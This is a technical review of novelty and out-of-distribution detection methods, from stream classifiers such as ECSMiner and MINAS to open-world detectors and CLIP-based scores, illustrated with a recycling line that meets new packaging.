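Fitting a detector to a collection of unfamiliar pictures can make it seem better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than it is. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors on half of a set of unseen pictures and tested them on the other half, as is common, then repeated the test on a set from a different source. On CIFAR-100, a simple linear detector reached an AUROC of 94.5% in the first test but 74.7% in the second. A score with nothing fitted to unseen pictures reached 80.8%. The detector had mostly learned to recognise the particular collection. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set did not cause this problem. At the recycling plant, a detector tuned on odd objects from the storeroom may learn to recognise objects from that storeroom but be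 poor at detecting other unfamiliar objects.

### Whether better classifiers detect more

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks with higher accuracy on known classes also tended to be better at detecting unseen ones. The correlation between accuracy and detection AUROC was 0.95 on small benchmarks. On ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unseen classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. The researchers then trained an ordinary classifier for longer and on more varied images, among other changes, and used its largest logit as the score. This method set new records on four of six standard benchmarks, beating methods designed to detect unseen classes.

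Their explanation is that more accurate networks are usually better calibrated, which makes low confidence a more meaningful warning. In a well-calibrated network, predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. But calibration is defined on known classes, so it doesn't strictly imply anything about objects outside them.

Results from Krumpl and colleagues suggest a more mechanical reason: a more accurate network misclassifies fewer known pictures, and those are hard to tell from unseen ones because they also have low confidence. With the highest softmax probability as the score, the AUROC was 90.7% when they compared unseen pictures with correctly classified known ones, but only 67.7% with misclassified ones. If both figures stayed the same, raising accuracy from 76% to 92% would lift the overall AUROC from 85.2% to 88.9%. The nearest-neighbour score has less to gain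 because it depends less on correctness, with an AUROC of 89.1% for correctly classified pictures and 84.0% for misclassified ones.

Later tests limit the original finding. Across Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks, detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and declined slightly above it. The correlation above that level was only −0.08, so it is probably safer to conclude that further gains in accuracy don't help than that they do harm. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the change to training techniques, such as blending pairs of images, that raise accuracy but push features closer together. *TS-OOD* (2025), which tested time series instead of images, found a strong link between accuracy and detection for distance and energy scores but a weaker one for softmax-based scores.

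A mediocre classifier seems to limit how well any unfamiliarity score works. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a network classified known types of epileptic seizure with 55% to 74% accuracy. Its AUROC for detecting unseen types was 64% using the energy score and 55% using the highest class probability.

Pretraining also complicates comparisons between large networks. The most accurate ones have often been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes some of the "unseen" classes in these tests. Vaze and colleagues noticed this for one of their own networks. The test scores may therefore overstate how well such a network would detect an eleventh kind of packaging that came onto the market last month, which pretraining would not have covered.

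### Whether the scores measure novelty at all

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach because its scores measure something other than whether an input belongs to an unseen class. Scores based on logits measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and scores based on features measure whether the features are unusual.

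In one of their experiments, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A network can separate those three classes without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so it gave dogs nearly the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, little better than guessing. The recycling line may have the same problem. If none of the ten known kinds differ in the sheen that separates compostable from ordinary plastic, the network may have discarded that information before any score is computed.

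The opposite error, flagging a familiar input as new, also occurs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, which lowers the network's confidence even though nothing in them is new. Scores based on logits separated such photographs from unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Li and colleagues also tried the obvious fixes. They trained one network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional "neither" class. It correctly classified bottles and cans as "neither" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Methods that estimate the uncertainty in a network's weights got worse with more training data, because that uncertainty shrank while unseen classes remained just as possible. Larger networks did better, but the improvement with size was slow.

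One reply is that a score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing, as body temperature is for infection. The low acceptance rates for distant classes show that unseen classes often have unusual features, and Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Part of their evidence that some errors are unavoidable is also weaker than it seems. They trained a linear classifier on features from both known and unseen classes and treated its remaining errors, over 5 points of AUROC for the largest network, as a limit for any feature-based method, but a non-linear method might separate features that a linear one cannot. The objection still holds for classes that differ from known ones only in ways the network did not need to learn during training, as new packaging often does.

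### What training on known classes cannot guarantee

The second objection is mathematical. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in several settings, no algorithm trained only on known classes is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as its training data grows.

A simple case gives the intuition, though not their proof. Any useful detector has to accept some region of feature space as known. Nothing in the training data prevents a future class from falling entirely inside that region, and the detector would miss every object in that class. A million more pictures of cans and cartons would not help, because they contain no information about what a packaging company will design next year.

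Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, weaken the requirement from uniform to non-uniform learnability. The amount of training data needed can then depend on the case, rather than one amount having to be enough for every possible case. Several of the negative results become positive under this weaker requirement, and Garov and Chaudhuri give algorithms for the cases where detection is learnable.

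Both replies still require an assumption about where unseen classes will fall. The plant can at least test its assumption by training on nine of its ten kinds, counting how often the detector flags the tenth, and repeating this for each kind. If the detector misses most food trays when trained without them, it will probably miss a similar new kind. The seizure benchmark used a version of this test.

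### False flags from lighting and cameras

All of these tests rely on known objects still looking the way they did when someone set the threshold. A dimmer lamp, a replacement camera or a scratched lens causes virtual drift in every class at once, so the features of ordinary cans may move away from those of the training examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding more pictures of known classes to the ImageNet test. Some were blurred or otherwise corrupted, some showed the objects in another style, such as drawings, and some were new photographs collected separately. A good detector should accept all of them, but the AUROC for near classes fell by more than 10 points for most methods. When the highest softmax probability was used as the score, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near classes and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far ones.

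The network's accuracy on known classes also fell, from 76% to 54%, so it would have misclassified many of the altered pictures it flagged. Flagging those pictures can still help avoid sorting errors, but it doesn't help find new classes.

A failing lamp could make the detector's flags on the belt much less reliable. Suppose the failure raises the share of known objects flagged from 5% to 20%, while the detector still flags 80% of objects from unseen classes. If 100 of 10,000 objects are from unseen classes, the detector now flags 80 of them along with 1,980 known objects, so only about 4% of its flags are correct.

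Training on artificially varied pictures helps a little. One such method raised the near-class AUROC on the altered test from 60.8% to 63.1%. Li and colleagues found that training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved the detection of most unseen classes but cut accuracy on altered pictures of known ones by more than 10%. The plant could also reset the threshold using pictures taken under the new lighting, but somebody would have to check those pictures first, because if they include compostable cups, the cups will pass as normal under the new threshold.

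## Recognising a new class from a group of flagged inputs

Of the 575 flagged objects in the earlier example, only 80 came from unseen classes, so a single flag is weak evidence of a new class. Comparing the flagged objects with one another gives more information. The 495 known objects are unusual in different ways, such as being crushed, torn or half hidden under a tray. Suppose they fall into 50 such groups of about ten objects each, while the 80 unseen objects are all compostable cups that look alike. The cups then stand out as by far the largest group, although no single cup stood out from the other flagged objects.

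OLINDDA, from 2007, was one of the earliest methods to use groups of flagged inputs on a changing stream, according to Gaudreault's doctoral thesis, *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams* (University of Ottawa, 2026). It treats all known classes as a single "normal" class and divides its examples into clusters. Objects outside these clusters go to a buffer, which the method searches from time to time for tight new clusters. It treats a new cluster as drift if it lies near the centre of the known data, and as a new class if it lies further out.

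### How ECSMiner collects evidence

Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009) introduced ECSMiner, which distinguishes between the known classes, in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*. It divides the stream into chunks of 2,000 objects and trains one model on each chunk once the labels arrive. It keeps an ensemble of six models and, when a new one is ready, discards the least accurate of the seven on the latest labelled chunk.

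For each model, ECSMiner also groups the training examples into 50 clusters. For each cluster, it stores the number of examples, their centre, and their average and maximum distances from that centre. It then deletes the examples, so each model needs little memory.

Each summary describes a ball in feature space. If a new object lies inside a ball, it is closer to that cluster's centre than at least one training example was. It probably belongs to a known class, so the six models vote on its label immediately. If the object lies outside every ball of all six models, it goes into a buffer. This rule keeps out objects that lie outside one model's balls only because that model's chunk contained few similar objects.

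At most once every 50 arrivals, ECSMiner examines the buffer. It measures how far a buffered object is, on average, from its q nearest neighbours in the closest known class, and how far it is from its q nearest neighbours among the other flagged objects. In the main experiments, q was 50. The two averages give the q-neighbourhood silhouette coefficient:

coefficient = (distance to known class − distance to flagged objects) / the larger of the two

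The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. A compostable cup at a distance of 5 from the plastic cups and 2 from the other flagged objects gets (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. A bowling ball at a distance of 9 from the nearest known class and 10 from the other flagged objects gets (9 − 10)/10 = −0.1. Its score is low, even though it is very unfamiliar, because nothing else in the buffer resembles it.

A model votes for a new class if more than q buffered objects have a positive coefficient measured against that model's clusters. ECSMiner declares a new class only if all six models vote for it.

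Comparing every buffered object with every other one gets slow as the buffer grows, so ECSMiner first clusters the buffer and calculates one coefficient per cluster. For a buffer of 400 objects, it calculates ten coefficients instead of 400. Masud and colleagues calculate that this shortcut changes a coefficient by at most 1/30 when the coefficient is 0.9 or higher, as it usually was for new classes in their data.

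### How long a decision can wait

Waiting for a group to form leaves some objects unclassified for a while. Masud and colleagues set two time limits, both counted in arrivals. Tc is the number of further objects that may arrive before ECSMiner must assign a class, and Tl is the label delay. Tc must be shorter than Tl, because otherwise the system could wait for the true label and would not need a classifier. Their main comparison used a Tc of 400 and a Tl of 1,000, which would be 24 minutes and one hour on the recycling line.

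The current models label an object when it reaches its deadline, but the object can stay in the buffer as evidence until 2,000 more objects have arrived. It leaves earlier if an updated model recognises it or if its true label turns out to be a known class.

Suppose compostable cups make up 10% of the stream and all of them go into the buffer. The 51st cup, which meets the requirement of "more than 50", arrives after about 510 objects, or 31 minutes. By then, about 11 cups have passed their 24-minute deadline and received the label of a known class. A longer Tc would have kept them undecided until the 51st cup arrived, and in the experiments a longer Tc reduced the share of new-class objects that ECSMiner missed. On a belt, a postponed decision is only useful if the object is held as well, so the plant would need a holding bin for flagged objects, which otherwise pass the air jets within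 seconds.

### The Forest Cover experiment

Masud and colleagues measured three error rates:

- The missed-new rate is the share of new-class objects that received the label of a known class.
- The false-new rate is the share of known objects that the method declared new.
- The overall error is the share of all objects with a wrong label, including known objects that the method confused with another known class.

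Suppose 100 of 1,000 objects are compostable cups, the new class. If the method misses 10 of them, declares 27 of the 900 known objects new and assigns another 45 known objects to the wrong known class, the missed-new rate is 10%, the false-new rate is 3% and the overall error is 8.2%.

The Forest Cover dataset describes about 581,000 patches of land by 54 attributes, and the task is to identify which of seven types of forest grows on each patch. Masud and colleagues ordered the data so that each chunk contained two or three types and new types appeared at random points. For comparison, they paired OLINDDA with a separate ensemble classifier. Because OLINDDA allows only one normal class, they ran it both with one copy for each known class and with a single copy for all of them.

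| Method, using decision trees | Missed-new rate | False-new rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 0.2% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| OLINDDA, one copy per class | 30.7% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| OLINDDA, single copy | 70.1% | 0.2% | 8.5% |

According to Masud and colleagues, OLINDDA missed so much because it assumes that the normal data fill a sphere and that a new class is at least as dense as the normal data. It therefore never recognises a sparser class. The single copy also added each new class to its "normal" data, which came to cover such a broad region that later new classes fell inside it.

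ECSMiner's advantage depends on how common new classes are. Compared with one OLINDDA copy per class, it detected another 30.5% of new-class objects but wrongly labelled another 1.9% of known-class objects as new. At those rates, the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra detections whenever new classes made up less than about 6% of the stream. The choice of model also matters. With nearest-neighbour models instead of decision trees, ECSMiner missed 8.4% of new-class objects in the same data, and its overall error was 3.6%, compared with 4.1% and 4.6% for the two baselines.

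The arranged order probably helped as well. When a chunk holds only two or three types of forest, a new type is likely to make up a large part of it and fill the buffer quickly. An eleventh kind of packaging would usually start as a much smaller share of the inputs.

### Working without later labels

ECSMiner assumes that every object's true label eventually arrives, but the plant's staff can check only 2% of objects. *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes* (Mu, Ting and Zhou, 2016) assumes that no labels arrive after deployment. Its method, SENCForest, builds trees that split the training data at random until the examples are separated. An unusual example tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so a short path through a tree suggests that an example is unusual.

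Some training examples are unusual too, such as a badly dented can, so SENCForest draws a ball that just covers the training examples in each region of unusual examples. If a new object in the region falls inside the ball, SENCForest treats it as an odd member of a known class and gives it the most common label there. Otherwise, it assigns the object to a new class.

SENCForest decides immediately whether each object belongs to a new class, so it would declare a single bowling ball a new class. It uses its buffer for learning, not for making this decision. Once the buffer is full, the existing trees grow new branches from its contents, without needing the original training examples.

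MINAS, from 2016, also works without later labels, but it needs a group of similar objects to recognise a new class. According to Gaudreault, it represents each known class by several small clusters and buffers any object that falls outside all of them. When it finds a sufficiently large and compact cluster in the buffer, it measures the distance to the nearest known cluster. If the distance is below a threshold, MINAS treats the new cluster as a changed form of that known cluster's class. Otherwise, it records a new class, which it can keep separate from other new classes.

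Komorniczak compared ECSMiner and MINAS on synthetic streams of 40,000 objects, each with 50 numeric features. Both methods learned two classes from the first 200 objects and received no updates after that. The table covers the streams in which five new classes appeared, at three levels of class separation.

| Separation | ECSMiner, missed-new | ECSMiner, false-new | MINAS, missed-new | MINAS, false-new |
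|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 52.7% | 26.9% | 94.2% | 3.0% |
| Medium | 7.3% | 33.6% | 66.8% | 3.2% |
| High | 0.4% | 31.4% | 19.8% | 3.0% |

MINAS rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly every new object when the classes lay close together. ECSMiner detected far more new objects but also labelled about three in ten known objects as new. A likely cause of these false alarms is that balls drawn around 200 examples cover little of a 50-dimensional space, and ECSMiner could not redraw them without labels. Drift was not the cause, because these streams contained none.

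### CASCADE

Gaudreault developed CASCADE to work without later labels and with little tuning. It trains a separate classifier for each known class to estimate the probability that an object belongs to that class, and gives each classifier its own threshold. If at least one classifier accepts an object, another classifier chooses the final label. If all of them reject it, CASCADE puts the object in a buffer.

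Once the buffer is large enough, CASCADE describes each object in it by its probabilities for the known classes, its distances to their centres, and a compressed version of its original features. It then repeatedly merges the most similar objects into clusters. Any cluster above a minimum size becomes a new class, and CASCADE trains another classifier to separate it from the known ones.

Gaudreault tested CASCADE on 11 datasets, including three of network attacks, with about half of the classes known at the start. The main score, M1, is the harmonic mean of the share of new-class objects recognised as new and the share of known-class objects recognised as known, so it is zero if either share is zero.

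| Method | Labels received during the stream | Average M1 |
|---|---|---|
| ECHO | Some, for uncertain objects | 0.53 |
| CASCADE | None | 0.45 |
| MINAS | None | 0.32 |
| ECSMiner | All, after a delay | 0.31 |
| ECSMiner without labels | None | 0.09 |

CASCADE scored highest among the three label-free methods on 8 of the 11 datasets, although its lead over MINAS was not statistically significant. On a dataset of ranked nursery school applications, it scored zero because it recognised none of the new classes.

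ECSMiner's 0.31 is far below its Forest Cover result, which would be an M1 of 0.98. The data, tuning and order of arrival all differed, and in these streams all the new classes could appear from the start. Gaudreault showed how much such choices matter in a separate experiment, where using 80% instead of 20% of the known objects for initial training left fewer of them in the stream and lowered ECSMiner's average M1 by 0.23 on data with one known and one new class.

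Recognising objects as new is easier than grouping them into the right class. The 11 datasets contained 26 new classes, of which CASCADE formed a separate group for 13 and MINAS for 16. For the 12 classes that both methods found, MINAS needed an average of 58 objects per class and CASCADE needed 138. Across all the classes each method found, the MINAS average was higher, at 260 objects against 131, because it includes two insect classes that took more than 1,600 objects each and that CASCADE never found. If ten compostable cups pass the camera each hour, the 138 objects that CASCADE needed would take nearly 14 hours to arrive.

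### Starting a class from one object

Nearly all these tests used tables of measurements. Researchers who work with images have studied a stricter version of the problem, in which the system must immediately assign each object to an existing class or start a new class with it.

*TALON* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) represents each class by a prototype, an average of its members' features. If an object is not similar enough to any prototype, it becomes the prototype of a new class. One torn carton could therefore start its own class, and the next torn carton might start another. Wu and colleagues call this category explosion. On photographs of 200 bird species, an earlier method, SMILE, produced 2,910 classes with its longest feature codes and 924 with its shortest.

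TALON produced 153 groups for 200 species, so some species were merged or lost. It trains the network to keep classes compact and well separated. It also moves a prototype only slightly until several objects support it, so an unusual object has little influence if no similar ones follow. TALON correctly labelled 60.7% of the photographs of known species, but only 37.8% of those of new species.

Gu, Teng and He (2026), in *DP-BOA*, object that such methods start a new class only because no existing one fits, without asking how well the object fits the idea of a new class. Their method compares the two directly:

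- evidence for class k = (number of objects in class k) × (how well the object fits class k)
- evidence for a new class = α × (how well the object fits a typical new class)

Here α is a constant that sets how readily new classes appear, and the typical new class is a broad distribution estimated from the known classes. Suppose α is 1 and the system has seen 900 clear plastic cups. It will start a new class only if an object fits the broad distribution more than 900 times as well as it fits the class "clear plastic cup". If a compostable cup passes this test, it becomes the first member of a new class, which the next compostable cup can join. The expected appearance of that class is vague at first and becomes more precise with each addition.

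Gu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on the standard benchmarks, particularly for new classes. They also warn that early mistakes can spread. If a torn carton starts a class and three compostable cups are added to it, later decisions will rely on that mixture. ECSMiner is less prone to this problem because it can examine 50 cups together before making a decision.

### When grouping fails

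A rare class may never produce a large enough group. ECSMiner keeps an object in the buffer for at most 2,000 arrivals and needs more than 50 similar ones, so a class has to make up more than 2.5% of the stream. If compostable cups make up 1%, the buffer never holds more than about 20 of them. Masud and colleagues found that values of q from 20 to 100 worked best, but even 20 would barely be low enough, and lower values led to more false alarms in their tests. Keeping objects longer would collect more cups, but also more crushed and torn packaging. Gaudreault, who reviewed more than 150 papers, found no method that directly addresses classes whose members arrive far apart.

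The opposite problem is treating two new classes as one, which can happen when they arrive together. If a new kind of pouch appears in the same week as the cups, ECSMiner labels both "novel" and can separate them only after it has trained on their true labels. MINAS and CASCADE can form two groups, but may still merge them if the pouches and cups look similar. CASCADE would then train a classifier on the merged group as if it were one class. M1 doesn't count this mistake, because both kinds of object are new.

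Drift can also produce a compact group. Matte cans resemble one another and differ from the glossy cans in the training data, so they could get positive coefficients just as compostable cups do. Gaudreault notes that ECSMiner identifies both drift and new classes as novelty. Masud and colleagues report a false-new rate of 0.0% for ECSMiner on a synthetic stream with drift and no new classes, but only the boundary between two classes moved in that stream. The objects kept coming from the same region of feature space, so few of them could have looked unfamiliar.

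In a second synthetic stream, the classes moved at a steady rate, and ECSMiner's false-new rate was still only 0.02%. Labels kept arriving, so ECSMiner could retrain as the classes moved. A sudden switch to matte cans would be a harder test. MINAS could treat the matte cans as a changed form of "drinks can" if its distance threshold were high enough, but it might then also treat compostable cups as a changed form of "clear plastic cup".

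ECSMiner also forgets classes. When none of its newer models was trained on a class, it discards the older models that were, and it will label the class as new if the class returns. MINAS instead moves unused clusters to a long-term memory, so it can recognise a returning class.

All of these methods rely on similar objects having similar features. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this, because turning a cup slightly changes many pixel values. Features from a pretrained network are usually better, but how well they work depends on the classes. Wu and colleagues ran TALON with DINO, a network trained on images alone, and with CLIP. Accuracy on new car models was 22.0% with DINO and 43.6% with CLIP, but on new breeds of cats and dogs it was 74.8% with DINO and 63.3% with CLIP.

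A plant can't run that comparison for packaging that doesn't exist yet. Waiting for a group of flagged inputs also doesn't help with cups that the network can't tell from plastic ones, because those cups never reach the buffer.

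## Unseen objects in object detectors and vision-language models

Every method so far starts with a picture of a single object. On a crowded belt, one picture may show a dozen objects, some half covered by others. An object detector has to find each object and draw a box around it before labeling it. If it draws no box around a compostable cup, the cup gets no class or novelty score and never reaches the buffer.

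### Why detectors overlook unseen objects

A typical detector proposes several hundred regions of an image and then decides which contain objects. Annotators draw boxes only around objects of known classes in the training images, and training treats every other region as background. *Looking Beyond the Known* (Majee, Gangrade and Iyer, 2025) reports that typically about 10 of roughly 500 proposed regions in an image match known objects, and the other 490 count as background. If umbrellas appear in some training images but are not a known class, the detector learns to ignore them.

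The detector can therefore overlook an unseen object, or it can box the object and give it a known label. *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors in aerial images, where an unseen class may be a subtype of a known one, such as a new type of warship. The two errors compound, so if a detector boxes 60% of the compostable cups and flags 80% of those as unknown, it flags only 48% of all the cups.

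Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025), in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, suspect that this is a fundamental limit of methods that rely on images alone. Such a detector learns what counts as an object mainly from the known classes, so it is more likely to box unseen objects that resemble them. Novelty scores, by contrast, work best on unseen classes that look very different from the known ones. A detector would probably box the compostable cup but label it plastic, and it might miss a tangle of strapping that a novelty score would easily flag.

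### The open-world detection cycle

Joseph and colleagues defined open-world object detection in 2021 as a cycle:

1. The detector labels objects of known classes and marks other objects as "unknown".
2. A person looks through the unknown objects and names the classes that matter.
3. The detector learns the new names from labelled examples, without retraining on all its old data.
4. The cycle repeats with the longer list of known classes.

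The standard test simulates this by dividing 80 classes of everyday objects into four groups of 20. The detector first learns one group while the other 60 classes count as unknown. It then learns the second group, which leaves 40 unknown, and so on until it has learned all 80.

The main measure for unseen classes is unknown recall:

unknown recall = unseen objects that the detector boxes and marks "unknown" / all unseen objects in the test pictures

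If a detector marks 50 of 200 unseen objects as unknown, overlooks 80 and gives the other 70 a known label, its unknown recall is 25%. The table shows results at the first three stages of the test. Its last column gives mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for how completely and correctly a detector finds objects of known classes.

| Detector | Unknown recall, 20 known classes | Unknown recall, 40 known classes | Unknown recall, 60 known classes | mAP, 20 known classes |
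|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE (2021) | 4.9% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 56.0 |
| PROB (2023) | 19.4% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 59.5 |
| BOUND (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) | 20.9% | 20.6% | 22.0% | 57.9 |
| OrthogonalDet | 24.6% | 26.3% | 29.1% | 61.3 |
| CROWD (Majee and colleagues, 2025) | 57.9% | 53.6% | 69.6% | 61.7 |

CROWD more than doubled the previous best result by training the detector on examples of unknown objects. It first discards regions that probably contain no object, then sets aside as background the remaining regions that differ most from the known classes. It then picks the ten regions in each picture that differ most from both the known objects and this background, and trains the detector to treat them as unknown.

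Unknown recall doesn't count false alarms, so a detector can raise it by marking more boxes as unknown. Researchers can't easily correct for this, because the test images contain many unannotated objects. A box around an unannotated lamp may be correct but would still lower the measured precision. At least CROWD's gain did not come with lower accuracy on the known classes, where its mAP was slightly higher than OrthogonalDet's.

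In the same experiments, with 20 known classes, OrthogonalDet gave a known label to 4,148 unseen objects and CROWD to 3,823, only 8% fewer. Most of CROWD's gain in recall therefore probably came from objects that OrthogonalDet had not detected. This is less encouraging for the recycling line, where a cup that looks like plastic is more likely to be mislabeled than missed.

BOUND assigns a broad category to each unknown object, such as "land vehicle" for an excavator. Zhang, Lu and Betz tested it on about 1,200 classes, a third of them unseen. It found 26.8% of the unseen objects and gave 79.5% of those the right broad category when the categories formed a three-level hierarchy. With five levels, only 38.1% were right. A sorting line could use even a rough category, for example by sending every "unknown container" to a holding bin.

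### Naming a new class with OW-CLIP

*OW-CLIP* (Duan, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a system for the human part of the cycle. It groups the unknown objects by similarity and shows them as points on a screen. The user draws a line around a cluster, looks at the pictures in it and types a name. A language model then generates phrases that describe the class's appearance, and the user keeps the accurate ones. The user also separates pictures of whole objects from pictures that show only part of one.

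The system then trains a small set of added parameters for CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and leaves CLIP's original weights unchanged. During this training, it crops pictures at random and lowers the target confidence to match how much of the object remains. A crop that keeps 70% of a zebra has a target of 70% for "zebra", and the other classes share the remaining 30%. Duan and colleagues added this step because CLIP sometimes matched part of a zebra to the word "zebra" more strongly than it matched the whole animal.

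The best results came from about 220 pictures and four phrases per class, which took the user four minutes for a simple class and six to nine for a complex one. If 100 compostable cups pass the camera each hour and the detector flags them all, the plant would have enough pictures after a little over two hours.

In the test with 40 classes, OW-CLIP reached an mAP of 40.0 with 4,391 annotations. RandBox, the strongest detector in the comparison, reached 45.2 with 113,741 annotations, but only 33.7 when Duan and colleagues cut its training data to 5,528. The quality of the examples seems to have mattered as well as their number. OW-CLIP's mAP fell to 37.2 when it used class names without descriptive phrases, and to 33.3 when the researchers also stopped sorting the pictures, removed the cropping step and used crowdsourced images.

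### Classifying by comparing pictures with words

CLIP can also classify objects without any training on their classes. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which were trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place each image close to its description in a shared feature space. To classify an object, the user supplies a list of class names and puts each one in a sentence such as "this is a photo of a drinks can". CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, which is 1 if their features point in the same direction, and chooses the name with the highest similarity.

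The plant can therefore add a class by adding its name to the list. If the manager hears that local cafés are switching to compostable cups, they can add "compostable cup" that day, before any reach the belt.

But the list is still finite, and the system still chooses from it. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that such models still assume every object belongs to a listed class. The list of names has replaced the list of training classes. If an object's name is missing, the system will give it one of the other names, even if CLIP was trained on thousands of pictures of that object.

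A name on the list may also not help the model recognise an object. "Compostable" describes a cup's material, which may not be visible in a photograph. If a product came onto the market after the training data was collected, the data contains no pictures of it paired with its name. The model can then recognise the product only if the name describes something visible, as "cup with a green rim" does.

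### Novelty scores from similarities

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced a novelty score called maximum concept matching, or MCM. It applies a softmax to the similarities s between the picture and the K names on the list:

novelty = 1 − maxₖ [exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)], summed over j = 1 to K

The temperature τ controls how strongly the formula magnifies differences between similarities. Suppose a drinks can has a similarity of 0.30 to its own name and 0.10 to each of the other nine names, while an unseen object has a similarity of 0.20 to one name and 0.15 to the rest. With τ at 1, which Ming and colleagues used for most of their tests, the highest probabilities are 11.9% for the can and 10.5% for the unseen object, and a threshold can separate them. With τ at 0.01, they would be almost 100% and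 94%, so the unseen object would also look like a confident match.

In ordinary classifiers, the softmax discards useful information about the overall level of the scores. Ming and colleagues found that the softmax helps with CLIP, whose similarities all lie in a narrow range, because it measures how far the best-matching name stands out from the others. MCM reached an average AUROC of 91.5% when distinguishing pictures of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from pictures of plants, scenes and textures. It did worse with longer lists of classes, accepting 0.3% of the unseen pictures as known with ten ImageNet classes but 32.6% with 100.

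Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add names for things that should not match. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from a large dictionary, measures how close each one is to the known class names, and keeps the 10,000 that are furthest away. The novelty score is the share of the total that goes to these negative names:

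novelty = Σ exp(nⱼ/τ) / [Σ exp(sₖ/τ) + Σ exp(nⱼ/τ)]

Here sₖ is the picture's similarity to known name k, and nⱼ is its similarity to negative name j. If a picture of a bowling ball has a similarity of 0.22 to its closest known name and 0.27 to a negative name, its novelty score is 99.3% with τ at 0.01, ignoring all other names. Tested on the same kinds of unseen pictures as MCM, NegLabel reached an AUROC of 94.2% and accepted 25.4% of the unseen pictures as known.

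NegLabel is less promising for the compostable cup, because its selection step would probably discard "paper cup" and "beaker", which are close in meaning to "clear plastic cup". If the cup has a similarity of 0.27 to "clear plastic cup" and at most 0.20 to any remaining negative name, its novelty score is about 0.1%.

In *NegAS*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) partly address this in detectors that accept a list of names. They ask a language model to name things that look like the known classes but mean something different, and keep only the names that match the appearance of known objects. Compared with the baseline detector, this cut the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate by 11.4% on one collection of photographs and by 25.5% on another. The last step still favours names that are far in meaning from the known ones, so the method remains weak on near-synonyms.

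### What happens when the right name is missing

Miller and colleagues tested six CLIP-type models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They showed each photograph twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once without the correct one, so every answer in the second round was wrong. They set a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first round. About half of the answers above this threshold were errors from the second round.

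That figure depends on half of the test pictures having no correct name on the list, a larger share than a recycling line would normally see. A fairer summary, calculated from the published counts, is that the models accepted between 53% and 69% of the pictures whose correct name was missing. A stricter threshold, at which 95% of the accepted answers were right, kept less than 12% of the correct answers.

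As Miller and colleagues added more class names to the list, up to a whole dictionary, the models became less accurate on the original classes and worse at rejecting pictures without a correct name. Adding 2,500 meaningless strings such as "braxl" as negative names worked better for some models. With ImageBind, they cut the wrong answers in the second round from 50,000 to 22,872, but accuracy in the first round fell from 76.8% to 68.4%.

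### Newer models and unfamiliar objects

These were models from 2024 and earlier. Multimodal language models, which write answers to questions about a picture, don't need a list. The plant could ask "What is this object?" and look up the right bin for the answer.

Vision-language models differ in whether they classify more accurately by answering freely or by choosing from a list. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compares the two methods on ImageNet photographs, matching each free answer to the closest class name. LLaVA-OV scored 70.6% with free answers and 52.8% with a list, while InternVL3.5 did slightly better with the list, at 72.4% against 68.2%. LLaVA-OV's list score was low partly because it gave answers that were not on the list, and matching those to the closest listed name raised the score to 62.8%. On the belt, an answer outside the list could indicate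 a new class or just be a mistake.

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 30,752 pictures covering 560 concepts. All 37 did worse on a harder subset of 14,285 pictures. Later models were not necessarily better than earlier ones, and models with higher overall scores did not always improve in every category, so waiting for the next model is not a reliable way to deal with unfamiliar objects.

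The most relevant test for the recycling line would use products launched after a model's training data ended, but none appears to have been published. The plant could run a small one by photographing the packaging of recent products and checking the model's answers.

Large pretrained models probably remove much of the problem for objects that are common in the world but missing from the plant's training data. A bowling ball is new to the sorting line, but any of these models will have been trained on pictures of many. They help much less with a product that is new to everyone, or with two materials that look alike in a photograph. Zhang, Lu and Betz suggest adding other sensors, such as thermal cameras, when pictures alone are not enough.

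### Simple perception

A model that knows what a compostable cup is can still misread a picture of one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

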